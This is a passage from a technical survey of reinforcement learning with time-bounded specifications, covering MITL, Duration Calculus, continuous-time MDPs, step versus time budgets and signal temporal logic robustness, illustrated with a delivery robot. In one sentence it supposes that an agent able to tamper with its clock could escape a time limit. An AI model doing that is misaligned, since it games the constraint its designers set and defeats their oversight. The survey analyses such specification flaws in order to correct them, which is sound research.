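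Wang and colleagues compile MITL into timed Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run if it meets the timed conditions repeatedly. They also train agents that can't see their exact position. In a 5 × 5 grid with full observation, the agent learned to visit cell a between steps 5 and 10 and cell b between steps 15 and 20, with or without a penalty for moving. In a 10 × 10 grid, the agent observed its true position with probability 0.9 and otherwise a neighbouring one, and each move went as intended with probability 0.8. The windows were steps 10 to 15 and 25 to 30, and the learned policy met them in about 90 percent of trials. The third test, in an office with 13 distinct observations, required the robot to visit the printer room at step 5 or later and an office at step 10 or later, with no deadline for either.

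The method's formal product contains the robot's state and the automaton's state but omits the clock, although the text later includes the clock in the state. An agent that sees only the robot's and automaton's states cannot tell how much of a window remains unless it can infer the time from a history of observations, as the agent in the 10 × 10 grid can.

The formula is also stricter than the tests. For the 5 × 5 grid it is G F[5,10] a ∧ G F[15,20] b, and both time windows apply from every step. At step 10, for example, it requires another visit to a between steps 15 and 20. The task as described has only one window for each cell, counted from the start, so the reported success applies to those windows and not to the full formula.

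### Duration Calculus

MITL limits when something happens. Some requirements limit how long something lasts in total, such as "spend at most 2 minutes of the trip in lifts", where the robot may ride several times. Duration Calculus is a logic for such requirements. It evaluates a formula over an interval of time and has three measurements:

- ℓ is the length of the interval.
- ∫P is the total time during which P is true.
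- ΣP is the number of times P is true.

Another operator, "chop", splits the interval into two parts and requires one formula to hold in the first and another in the second. The lift rule is ∫lift ≤ 2, meaning that the robot spends at most 2 time units in lifts in total. A timed automaton can't express this directly because its clocks never pause. A stopwatch automaton can, using a clock that runs only while the robot is in a lift.

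The logic is so expressive that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some run satisfies it, or find the best policy for every formula. Dole and colleagues (2021) recover decidability by restricting when a measurement may begin. In the event-triggered version, it begins at the last occurrence of some event, as with a one-time password that expires a fixed time after a purchase. In the time-triggered version, it begins at a whole-number time on a global clock.

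They also have to drop ∫P, because reachability remains undecidable for event-triggered automata with stopwatches. They compile the remaining fragment into deterministic timed automata and give a reward scheme under which maximising reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. However, this fragment can no longer express the lift rule.

Limiting the length of the run also recovers decidability, and it keeps ∫P. *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements* (Dole, Gupta et al., 2023) applies this approach to a published pacemaker specification. The limit suits pacemakers because each heartbeat restarts the timing requirements. With a fixed limit on the number of events, the stopwatch automaton has no loops, and deciding whether it accepts any run is NP-complete.

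The automata then serve as a shield that blocks badly timed pulses while the agent learns. In a simulated heart that dropped every third beat, a standard pacemaker always supplied the missing beat after a fixed interval of 15 time points. The learning agent followed the heart's own changing rhythm and paced two time points after the expected beat, unless that would have made the heart beat too fast. The shield blocked the agent's frequent attempts to pace immediately after an upper-chamber beat, which the requirements forbid. The heart model was deliberately simple, so the experiment shows that the shield can enforce such rules during learning, but not that the pacemaker would be safe in a patient.

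### What "real-time" means in these methods

The time bounds in Wang and colleagues' method are numbers of steps, counted by a single global clock, although they present the method as enforcing real-time constraints. If a robot's steps last between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, step 10 comes between 8 and 12 seconds after the start, so a robot that always arrives by step 10 can miss a 10-second deadline. With only one clock, the method also cannot express time windows that start at different events, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Xu and Topcu state that they also work with numbered steps.

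Roy and colleagues' continuous clocks measure real-valued time, but only waiting times can vary continuously. Every move takes exactly one unit, and neither Taxi nor Frozen Lake has built-in timing. Their experiments therefore test whether an agent can choose precise delays, but not how it would cope with moves of unpredictable length.

Fu and Topcu's model is the closest to a physical robot. The system moves continuously under random disturbances, and the deadline is in continuous time. They approximate the system with an MDP on a grid, checking the labels at regular intervals, and prove that the resulting policy approaches the optimum for the continuous system as the grid and the intervals become finer. If the intervals are too long, the robot could cross the goal region between two checks without the automaton registering the visit. Their planning method computes the policy from known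 equations of motion, so an agent that has to learn its environment's dynamics can't use it directly.

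## Counting steps or measuring elapsed time

The delivery robot's best route can depend on whether its budget is in steps or in minutes. Suppose each step of the slow route takes 1 minute and each step of the short route takes 4 minutes, because the robot has to wait for a lift. The slow route's 5 steps then take 5 minutes, and the short route's 2 steps take 8 minutes.

| Budget | Slow route succeeds | Short route succeeds | Best route |
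|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0 | 0.8 | short |
| 6 minutes | 1 | 0 | slow |

A robot trained on the 4-step budget takes the short route and always exceeds the 6-minute limit, while one trained on the 6-minute budget takes the slow route and always needs more than 4 steps.

With discounting, which route is better also depends on the unit. If the discount applies per step, the short route is better whenever γ is below 0.928. If it applies per minute, the slow route is worth γ⁵ and the short one 0.8γ⁸, so the slow route is better for every γ.

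### Models in which steps have a length

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) extends an ordinary MDP with a distribution F(t | s, a), the probability that action a in state s lasts at most t. The robot with 1-minute and 4-minute steps is an SMDP with fixed durations.

A continuous-time MDP is an SMDP in which every duration follows an exponential distribution. Falah, Guha and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP*, define it by rates. R(s, a, s′) is the rate at which action a moves the agent from s to s′, and λ(s, a) is the sum of these rates over all next states. Then

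F(t | s, a) = 1 − e^(−λ(s, a)·t)

T(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) / λ(s, a)

and the average duration is 1/λ(s, a). Like the random deadline that a discount implies, an exponential duration is memoryless. This is reasonable for a breakdown or the arrival of a request, but less so for a walk down a corridor, which takes about the same time on every trip.

If the step durations are exponentially distributed with the same averages, each step of the slow route has a rate of 1 per minute and each step of the short route 0.25 per minute. At the midpoint of the short route, the 0.25 splits into 0.2 for moving to the goal and 0.05 for getting lost.

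| Time budget | Slow route succeeds | Short route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.053 | 0.072 |
| 4 minutes | 0.371 | 0.211 |
| 6 minutes | 0.715 | 0.354 |
| 20 minutes | 1.000 | 0.768 |

The slow route now misses the 6-minute limit in 28 percent of runs, although it takes 5 minutes on average. The best route also depends on the time left. With 2 minutes left, five steps are less likely than two to all be quick enough, even though the two are slower on average and may end with the robot lost. The routes are equally good with about 2.4 minutes left. A robot that compared average times would choose the slow route however much time was left.

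### The best policy for a time budget

For a time budget, the recursion on remaining steps becomes a differential equation. Let V(s, t) be the best probability of reaching the goal from s with t minutes left. V is 1 at the goal, and V(s, 0) is 0 everywhere else. During a very short time dt, action a moves the agent to s′ with probability R(s, a, s′)·dt, and otherwise the agent stays in s with slightly less time. Letting dt shrink to zero gives

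dV(s, t)/dt = max over a of Σ R(s, a, s′) · (V(s′, t) − V(s, t))

Rabe and Schewe (2010) explain in *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* that an action's quality depends on both how soon it moves the agent and how much better off the agent is afterwards.

The equation lets the agent switch actions before a step ends. Verification researchers call a policy that may do so "late" and one that must commit to an action on entering a state "early". A late policy makes sense for the robot if it spends most of its first step waiting, either for a door to the slow route that opens after 1 minute on average or for a lift that comes after 4 minutes on average.

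With 2 minutes left at the depot, waiting for the door raises the success probability by 0.070 per minute, and waiting for the lift raises it by 0.061 per minute. The robot should therefore wait for the door, although committing to the slow route would succeed less often than committing to the short one. If the door is still shut when 1.9 minutes remain, the robot should turn to the lift. Being able to switch helps most when the two routes have similar chances of success. At 2.43 minutes, committing to either route succeeds with probability 0.10, while the late policy succeeds with probability 0.113. At 6 minutes, the gain is less than 0.001.

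This policy switches once. Rabe and Schewe prove that finitely many switches are always enough, settling a question that had been open for half a century. Their optimal policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state and the remaining time.

Rabe and Schewe show that an optimal policy needs only finitely many switches between actions. A finite number would not be enough if the advantage of one action over another crossed zero infinitely often, as x·sin(1/x) does when x approaches 0. While a policy keeps the same action in each state, however, its success probability is a sum of terms that multiply a polynomial in t by an exponential, and two different functions of this form can meet only finitely often in a bounded interval. Rabe and Schewe use this to show that every moment has a short interval around it with at most one switch, and finitely many such intervals cover the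 whole time budget. The switching times are almost always irrational, so a real controller has to round them. In the paper's example, the agent should switch when ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.35 time units remain.

### Turning time back into steps

Uniformisation converts a continuous-time MDP into one whose steps all have the same average duration. It uses a rate C at least as large as every λ(s, a). If an action's rate is below C, it adds a transition from the state back to itself with rate C − λ(s, a). For the robot with C = 1, the slow route is unchanged. An event on the short route moves the robot on with probability 1/4 and leaves it in place with probability 3/4.

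Events now occur at rate C whatever the robot does, so the number of events in t minutes follows a Poisson distribution with mean Ct. If the policy's action depends only on the state, its success probability is

Σ over k of e^(−Ct) · (Ct)^k / k! · p_k

where p_k is the probability of reaching the goal within k events, which a step-bounded calculation provides. The slow route has p_k = 0 up to k = 4 and p_k = 1 from k = 5, so the sum is the probability of at least five events. In 6 minutes this is 0.715, as before. A time budget is thus equivalent to a random step budget, like the random deadlines behind discounting but with a Poisson distribution instead of a geometric one.

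However, the extra events can change the information available to a policy. *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010) studies policies that depend on the current state and the number of steps so far, but not on elapsed time. In the uniformised model, this step count also includes events that leave the robot in place, which gives the policy a rough measure of elapsed time that it lacked in the original model. *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that uniformisation preserves the success probabilities of policies that use the total elapsed time, while other kinds of policy may gain or lose information.

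An added event also gives the robot a chance to change its action, which an early policy does not allow. *Optimal Continuous Time Markov Decisions* (Butkova, Hatefi and colleagues, 2015) removes this chance by adding copies of each state that keep the chosen action fixed until the robot actually moves. Without those copies, the calculation for a robot that has to commit at the depot would put its switch at 1.9 minutes instead of 2.4.

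A policy that sees the time can beat one that counts steps. Suppose the robot has 8 minutes in total, and loading, which counts as one step, takes 2 minutes in half of all runs and 6 in the rest. After one step, either 6 or 2 minutes remain. A robot with a clock can take the slow route in the first case and the short route in the second, and succeeds with probability 0.394. A robot that knows only that it has taken one step does best to take the slow route every time, and succeeds with probability 0.384. (The gap is small because neither route is likely to work with 2 minutes left.)

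A higher event rate makes the step count a more accurate measure of elapsed time. Butkova and colleagues compare 5 events at a rate of 0.5 with 100 events at a rate of 10. Both take 10 time units on average, but the standard deviation is about 4.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Their algorithm, Unif+, uses this effect by doubling the rate until a lower and an upper bound are close enough. At each rate, the lower bound comes from the best policy that counts events, and the upper bound comes from an unrealizable policy that is given the number of events in the remaining time in advance. In a comparison of five algorithms on seven applications, with about 2,350 configurations, no algorithm was always the fastest, but Unif+ was highly efficient except in some runs that required extreme precision.

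All these methods work through every state of the model. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (Ashok, Butkova and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that first simulates runs and keeps only the states they visit. It gets a lower bound on the success probability by treating all other states as failures, and an upper bound by treating them as successes. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm simulates more runs. In one small example with a time bound of 2, 40 percent of the states lie on a long chain that the agent is unlikely to get through in time, and removing them leaves the best success probability at 0.4584. The method was often orders of magnitude faster, but it gains little when most states matter.

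Numerical methods can approximate the best success probability to any precision. Deciding exactly whether it exceeds a given threshold is harder, because an approximation cannot distinguish a value equal to the threshold from one slightly above it. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2020), in *On Decidability of Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs*, prove that an algorithm for this exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproved statement about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. The algorithm relies on the result that an optimal policy makes finitely many switches. It tries 0 switches, then 1, then 2, until it finds the number an optimal policy makes, and then compares that policy's success probability with the threshold.

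Majumdar and colleagues also show that an algorithm that doesn't rely on the conjecture would solve the bounded continuous Skolem problem, which asks whether the output of a linear system crosses zero in a given interval. That problem had long been open when they wrote. If every state has only one action, the question is decidable without any conjecture, so the difficulty comes from locating the switches. An approximate answer is enough for an engineer who can accept an error of one in a million.

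### Learning with a time budget

The usual learning rule for continuous time is a version of Q-learning that Bradtke and Duff published in 1994. After an action that lasted τ and earned r, it moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + e^(−ατ) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where α sets the discount per unit of time. This gives the robot a discount per minute, but it doesn't give it a deadline. For a time budget, the estimates must also depend on the time left, which is a continuous quantity.

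*Policy learning for time-bounded reachability in Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that needs only a simulator to learn a policy that is a smooth function of both state and time. The algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, runs 1,000 simulations, and checks whether the success rate rose. If it did, the algorithm counts that direction as an improvement; otherwise, it counts the opposite one. Each update averages five such directions.

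The test case was a simulated epidemic in a population of 100, of whom 10 started out infected. Treatment made recovery ten times as fast but carried a small risk of death for everyone, healthy or infected. The goal was to have all 100 alive and healthy throughout the target period, from time 50 to time 60. The learned policy treated people mainly between times 33.75 and 52.5, and only when fewer than 20 were infected. Earlier treatment would have added risk without helping during the target period. After 600,000 simulations, the policy succeeded in about 65 percent of runs. Four different starting policies led to similar results, but the method guarantees only a local optimum, so a much better policy could exist.

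*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (Guo, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) compares episodes that end after a fixed number of opportunities to act with episodes that end after a fixed time. These opportunities arrive at random at a constant rate, and rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly during the episode. The learner divides time into bins and pools its experience within each one. The bins need to be narrow enough that rewards and transition probabilities change little within them, but wide enough to contain enough samples.

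Regret is the total reward the learner loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. With the best bin width, regret grows as T^(2/3) for both budgets, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In ordinary episodic problems regret grows as √T, so halving the average loss per episode takes about eight times as many episodes here, compared with four times there. One practical advantage of the time budget is that the learner needs only one table of states and time bins, whereas a fixed number of decisions requires a separate table for each number of decisions already made.

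These results assume that opportunities arrive at the same rate in every state and after every action. This assumption fails for the delivery robot because its choice of route determines how soon it can act again.

### Visits or time in goals without a deadline

The choice between counting and measuring also affects objectives that never end. Falah and colleagues define a requirement such as "keep returning to the good states" in two ways. The agent maximises the probability of visiting good states infinitely often under the satisfaction semantics, and the average share of time it spends in them under the expectation semantics. A robot that must keep returning to its charger, and touches it for one second every hour, meets the requirement under the satisfaction semantics but scores close to zero under the expectation semantics.

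In the paper's example, a rover on Mars can alternate forever between a safe base and a zone worth exploring. It can also take an action that probably leads to another such zone but may drop it into a crevasse. A single rover should alternate, because this meets the requirement with probability 1 and any risk of the crevasse lowers that. With a fleet of drones, losing a few is acceptable. The risky action then gives a higher average, because drones that alternate spend much of their time at the base.

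Each meaning needs its own reward. For satisfaction, the agent receives a reward of 1 with a small fixed probability each time it acts in a good state. For expectation, it receives 1 per unit of time spent there. Ordinary continuous-time Q-learning then finds the right policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and, for satisfaction, the probability of reward is small enough. A designer who used the satisfaction reward for an expectation objective would get a rover that visits good states often but leaves them quickly.

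### Steps, time and cost as weights

Steps and minutes are both weights that accumulate along a run. Let w(s, a) be the weight of taking action a in state s, and let the agent succeed if it reaches the goal before the total exceeds a budget b. A weight of 1 per action gives a step budget, and the action's duration gives a time budget. Its energy use or its price gives a cost budget. If the weights are positive whole numbers, the earlier recursion needs one change:

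V_b(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_{b − w(s, a)}(s′)

where V_b is 1 at the goal if b ≥ 0, and 0 everywhere if b is negative.

If an action has zero weight, as in Hahn and Hartmanns' example where only retries use up the budget, V_b appears on both sides of the equation and the algorithm has to solve an unbounded problem at each budget level. If the weight is random, the right-hand side must average over the weight as well as the next state. The agent must also track how much of the budget it has used, because the number of actions no longer determines the total.

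If weights are real numbers, the table would need infinitely many columns. A designer can round every weight up to get a lower bound on the success probability, and round every weight down to get an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, the rounding error is small. For continuous time, *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, 2013) uses differential equations instead, and treats a time bound as a cost bound with a cost of 1 per unit of time.

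Fu's method handles several budgets at once. Suppose the delivery robot has 6 minutes and 10 units of battery charge, the slow route uses 15 units because of a ramp, and the short route uses 4. The slow route meets the time limit and the short route meets the battery limit, but neither meets both. Checking each budget separately would miss this conflict. Fu proves that the best policy can choose actions without randomness, using only the current state and the amount of each cost so far. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of costs. A table needs about 10,000 entries per state for two budgets of 100 units, and about a million for three.

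### Whose step is it?

A step budget is exact only if the designer and the agent mean the same thing by a step. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A designer wants the columns of bricks to disappear from left to right, and writes

X(c₁ ∧ X(c₂ ∧ …))

where cᵢ stands for the removal of column i. The designer takes "next" to mean the next column removed. For the agent, the next step is the next frame of the game, so the formula demands a whole column in every frame. The designer could write F(c₁ ∧ F(c₂ ∧ …)) instead, which holds at any frame rate. But that formula puts no limit on what happens in between, so it would also accept a game in which column 5 went before column 1.

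De Giacomo and colleagues keep the original task formula and add the kind of clock formula described earlier. They evaluate the clock formula after every frame, on the whole trace so far, and evaluate the task formula only on the frames where the clock formula is true, when the clock "ticks". For Breakout, the clock should tick whenever a column is cleared, and also at the start, because the task formula begins with "next".

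Both formulas compile into finite automata, and a product combines them. If the task automaton is in state q and the clock automaton in state c, a label σ leads to

(δ(q, σ), δ_c(c, σ)), if δ_c(c, σ) is accepting

(q, δ_c(c, σ)), otherwise

where δ and δ_c are the two transition functions, and the clock ticks when its automaton enters an accepting state. The size of the product is at most the product of the two sizes, so a 6-state task with a 3-state clock needs at most 18 states.

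De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the construction to reward machines, which then give rewards only on ticks. They also prove that a clock adds no expressive power, since an equivalent formula without one always exists. But it can be much harder to read. "Next p" with a clock that ticks whenever q holds becomes

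¬q U (q ∧ X(¬q U (p ∧ q)))

and the general translation can make formulas several exponentials longer. It is better to keep the clock separate and combine the automata.

A clock formula can also turn a step deadline into a time deadline. If the environment adds the label "minute" at the start and every 60 seconds after that, and the clock ticks on that label, F≤6 goal means the robot must be at the goal at one of the first six minute marks. The environment then needs a real clock as a sensor. Events that the agent controls are a poor substitute, because a robot with a limit of three corridors can stand still for an hour without using up any of that limit. An agent that can tamper with its clock can also escape a limit in minutes.

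### Repeated actions and changed frame rates

Many agents repeat each chosen action for several frames, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. This can change how much time a step deadline allows, even if the formula stays the same. Suppose the delivery robot has a deadline of 4 decisions and a programmer makes it repeat every action once, so one decision covers two moves. The slow route's 5 moves now take 3 decisions and the short route's 2 moves take 1. The slow route used to miss the deadline and now always meets it, so the best route changes from short to slow, even though the building and the time the customer is willing to wait are the same.

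In a game that runs at 60 frames per second, a deadline of 300 steps means 5 seconds if each step is one frame.

| Change to the program | What 300 steps now means |
|---|---|
| none | 5 seconds |
| each action lasts 4 frames, and the counter counts decisions | 20 seconds |
| each action lasts 4 frames, and the counter counts frames | 5 seconds, or 75 decisions |
| 30 frames per second instead of 60 | 10 seconds |

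The discount factor changes in the same way. A γ of 0.99 per frame is about 0.96 per decision when each decision covers four frames. If the programmer leaves it at 0.99, the agent's effective horizon becomes about four times as long in frames. Two agents with the same reported deadline and γ may therefore have been trained on different tasks.

### Events between observations

When actions are repeated, an automaton that reads labels only when the agent makes a decision also misses the frames in between. A robot that must reach a checkpoint may drive over it in one of those frames and get no credit, while a robot that must never enter the lift may pass through it without the automaton recording a violation. Missing labels thus make "eventually" too strict and "always" too lenient, and the second error is worse because nobody notices it.

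Clock specifications can produce the same gaps. In one example from De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, the task is to reach b and the clock ticks only when a holds, so visits to b without a have no effect on the automaton. The designer may want this, but probably not with the minute clock above. If a robot reaches the desk 20 seconds after a tick, hands over the parcel and leaves within half a minute, it has made the delivery, but the automaton doesn't record it.

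One remedy is to merge the labels of all skipped frames into one set. This records every event but loses their order, so {A, B} doesn't show whether A came before B or B before A. A safer design updates the automaton on every frame, even while the agent repeats an action. The automaton then takes several steps per decision, and the agent observes the automaton's state after the last one.

A physical robot has no underlying frames, because it moves continuously between sensor readings. If a robot crosses a doorway 0.6 metres deep at no more than 2 metres per second, it stays inside for at least 0.3 seconds, so readings 0.3 seconds apart cannot miss the crossing. A robot that only clips a corner of a region can be inside for a much shorter time, so a designer who wants to forbid such contact should enlarge the forbidden region by the distance the robot can travel between readings.

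### Choosing the unit

A budget should be measured in whatever runs out. If a customer leaves after 6 minutes, the budget is elapsed time, because the customer leaves then however many decisions the robot has made. If a game allows 40 moves or a service allows three login attempts, the budget is a count, and thinking longer about each move or attempt does not use it up. If the battery runs out, the budget is energy. When two things can run out, the specification needs two budgets, because one cannot stand in for the other, as the example of the robot with a ramp and a lift shows.

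A step budget can safely replace a time budget when every step lasts the same known time. If durations vary, the designer can divide the time limit by the longest possible step and round down. A policy that keeps to this number of steps can't be late, but the conversion may be far too cautious. The robot's steps last up to 4 minutes, so a 6-minute limit allows only 1 step and rules out both routes, although the slow one always arrives in 5 minutes. Dividing by the average duration gives no guarantee. In the exponential example, the slow route's steps average 1 minute, but the route still misses the 6-minute limit in more than a quarter of runs. In both cases the designer should include the durations in the model and let the agent observe the remaining time.

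A time bound needs a definition, whatever its unit. For a bound of 300 steps, the definition should specify whether a step is a decision or a frame, how long it lasts, and how often the automaton reads the labels, because changing any of these changes the task.

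## Measuring how well a deadline is met with signal temporal logic

A robot that stops 10 centimetres short of the delivery area and one that never leaves the depot fail the formula F≤5 goal equally. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Ikemoto and Ushio used for their constraints, distinguishes these runs because its formulas refer to measurements, such as distance, instead of yes-or-no labels. It assigns each run a number, called its robustness, that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of the number is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula.

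Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the grammar:

φ ::= true | μ(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[a,b] φ

The function μ turns the measured state x into a number. If d is the robot's distance from the goal in metres, "within 1 metre of the goal" is 1 − d ≥ 0. The operators ∨, F and G are abbreviations, as in MITL. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ from time t onwards, the rules are:

ρ(μ ≥ 0, t) = μ(x(t))

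ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)

ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))

ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))

ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = max of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b

ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = min of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b

ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = max over the same t′ of min(ρ(ψ, t′), min of ρ(φ, t″) over t″ from t to t′)

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses the same minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". Donzé co-wrote the 2010 paper that much of this research cites for the definition. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* prints a maximum for "and", which must be a misprint, since a run could then satisfy "reach the goal and avoid the lift" by doing only one of the two. A robustness of exactly 0 does not show whether the run satisfies φ, because φ and ¬φ then have the same score.

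### Margins in space and in time

Suppose the delivery robot starts 10 metres from the goal and must come within 1 metre of it by time 5. The formula is F[0,5](1 − d ≥ 0), where d is the robot's distance from the goal in metres. The table shows two runs.

| Time | d, first run | 1 − d | d, second run | 1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −9 | 10 | −9 |
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 8 | −7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6 | −5 |
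| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The robustness is the largest value of 1 − d in the window, so the first run scores 0.3 and the second scores 0.8. A robot that is still 2 metres away at time 5 scores −1, and one that stays at the depot scores −9. The robustness also measures tolerance to error, so the first run would still satisfy the formula if every distance were wrong by just under 0.3 metres.

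The second run has the higher robustness even though it arrives at the last moment, while the first arrives three time units early. This is because F scores a run by its best moment in the window, regardless of when that moment occurs. A time margin instead measures how long the whole run could be delayed and still satisfy the formula. That margin is 3 for the first run and 0 for the second, so the ranking reverses. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents for robustness in time. A designer who keeps ordinary robustness can shorten the window instead. With F[0,4], the first run still scores 0.3 and the second scores −1.

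An agent trained on ordinary robustness may even take extra time to satisfy a condition by a wider margin. For a two-sided condition such as 5 < s < 10, the margin is min(10 − s, s − 5), and *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) points out that a state nearer the middle scores higher. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) had an agent reach a corner region of a 6 × 6 grid within 7 steps. The nearest square in the region was three diagonal moves away and had a margin of 0.5, while the corner itself was four moves away and had a margin of 1.5. An agent trained on robustness averaged a margin of 1.497, so it almost always went on to the corner, while one trained on satisfaction averaged 0.523. Both met the deadline in at least 99.9 percent of runs.

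### Average margin or probability of success

Once runs have scores, an agent can maximise the average robustness, E[ρ], instead of the satisfaction probability. These two objectives can favour different routes. Suppose both of the delivery robot's routes fit within the deadline. The slow route always ends 0.9 metres from the goal, and the short route ends exactly at the goal unless the robot gets lost.

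| Route | Success probability | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.1 |
| Short, never nearer than 3 metres when lost | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Short, never nearer than 9 metres when lost | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8 |

In the second row, the policy with four times the average robustness fails in one run out of five. In the third row, the ranking reverses, although the short route succeeds as often as before. The reversal occurs at 4.5 metres, a distance that makes no difference to a customer whose parcel has not arrived. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* rejects average robustness as an objective because high scores on a few runs can offset frequent violations in the average.

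Jones, Aksaray and colleagues made the opposite case a year before the grid experiment, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their main argument is that robustness gives partial credit for a near miss, while a reward for satisfaction alone gives none. Robustness also gives the agent something to aim for when no policy can satisfy the formula. If the deadline is impossible to meet, every policy has satisfaction probability 0, but the one with the best average robustness gets as close as it can.

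In one simulation, a robot had to enter a blue region and a green region in every window of 4 time units. After 1,200 episodes, the agent trained on robustness always satisfied the formula, while the agent trained on satisfaction never did. Aksaray and colleagues found a smaller gap on a similar task, with success rates after 2,000 episodes of 94 percent for robustness and 73 percent for satisfaction. Both results come from limited training, and Jones and colleagues note that with unlimited training, maximising the probability of satisfying the formula would do at least as well.

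They also prove that, under three assumptions, the policy with the highest average robustness has the highest satisfaction probability too. The main assumption is that states deeper inside the target region have higher margins. But the proof treats the average margins of successful and failed runs as fixed while the success probability increases. Changing the policy can change those margins, as it does for the delivery robot, so the theorem does not justify the objective in that case.

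Tolerance to noise is a better reason to care about robustness. If the slow route's stopping distance actually varies evenly between 0.7 and 1.1 metres, the route fails a quarter of the time and the short route is the better choice. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula would learn this if its simulator included the variation, but otherwise it has no reason to avoid a margin of 0.1. A designer can build in some tolerance without averaging margins by having the agent maximise the probability of satisfying a stricter formula, such as "within 0.7 metres by time 5".

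### Why robustness depends on history

The maximum and minimum in the rules range over the whole run, so the robustness is not a sum of rewards that each depend on the current state. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the goal with one step left. If it came within 0.2 metres earlier in the run, its score is already 0.8 and the last step can hardly change it, but if it has never been closer than 2 metres, the last step determines whether it meets the deadline.

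For one plain deadline, adding the time left and the best margin so far to the agent's state solves the problem. Each time the agent improves on its best margin, it can then receive a reward equal to the improvement. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final robustness minus the starting value, so ranking policies by their ordinary expected return also ranks them by average robustness.

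Nested formulas need more memory. For example, "visit A and B every 3 minutes for 10 minutes" is written G[0,7](F[0,3] A ∧ F[0,3] B), and whether the inner part holds depends on the last 3 minutes. Aksaray and colleagues therefore define the agent's state as a list of the last τ environment states, where τ is one more than the number of steps the inner formula covers. An environment with m states has up to m^τ such lists. Their test with a nested formula had 16 squares and τ = 3, and only 676 lists were possible because the robot could move just one square at a time. With 36 squares and τ = 11, the upper limit is about 10¹⁷.

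They also have to turn a maximum into a sum, because Q-learning adds rewards up. They use the approximation

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

which is too large by at most log(n)/β. The agent then receives e^(βρ) at each step for an "eventually" formula, without the logarithm. Aksaray and colleagues argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because the logarithm always increases, but that is true for a single run and can fail for an average over runs. With their β of 50, a certain margin of 0.1 is worth e⁵ ≈ 148, while a 1 percent chance of a margin of 0.5 is worth 0.01 × e²⁵, or about 720 million. The agent would take the gamble, so their bound on the loss from the approximation does not hold in general.

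The version that rewards satisfaction has a different fault. It gives e^β for every step in the target region, so with a deadline of 5 it favours the short route by about 3.2 to 1, just like the earlier reward for every step at the goal.

### Restricted formulas and optional time limits

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the list of recent states with one flag for each inner formula. For F[0,10] A, the flag jumps to 1 when the robot visits A, then falls by an equal amount every step, reaching 0 when the visit is too old to count. For G[0,10] A, it rises while the robot stays in A and drops to 0 when the robot leaves. Each flag counts steps and takes 11 values, so with 36 squares and two such formulas, the agent has 36 × 11 × 11 = 4,356 states to learn about. The method only handles formulas with one F or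 G on the outside and one more layer of them inside. It also keeps the exponential rewards, with the faults just described.

Li and colleagues avoid storing history by scoring each run once, when it ends. Their truncated LTL makes time limits optional and adds a "then" operator, written φ T ψ, which means that φ holds at least once before ψ does. They search directly for policy parameters that give high scores, with separate parameters for each time step. An "eventually" with no stated time limit still has a deadline, which is the last step of the episode.

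In simulation, a three-jointed arm had to reach a point and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, in episodes of 200 steps. Agents trained on robustness learned faster and ended with higher robustness than agents trained on hand-written rewards. The comparison favours the agents trained on robustness, because it was also used to measure performance. A physical Baxter robot also learned to place a piece of toast using this method.

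### Committing to a schedule

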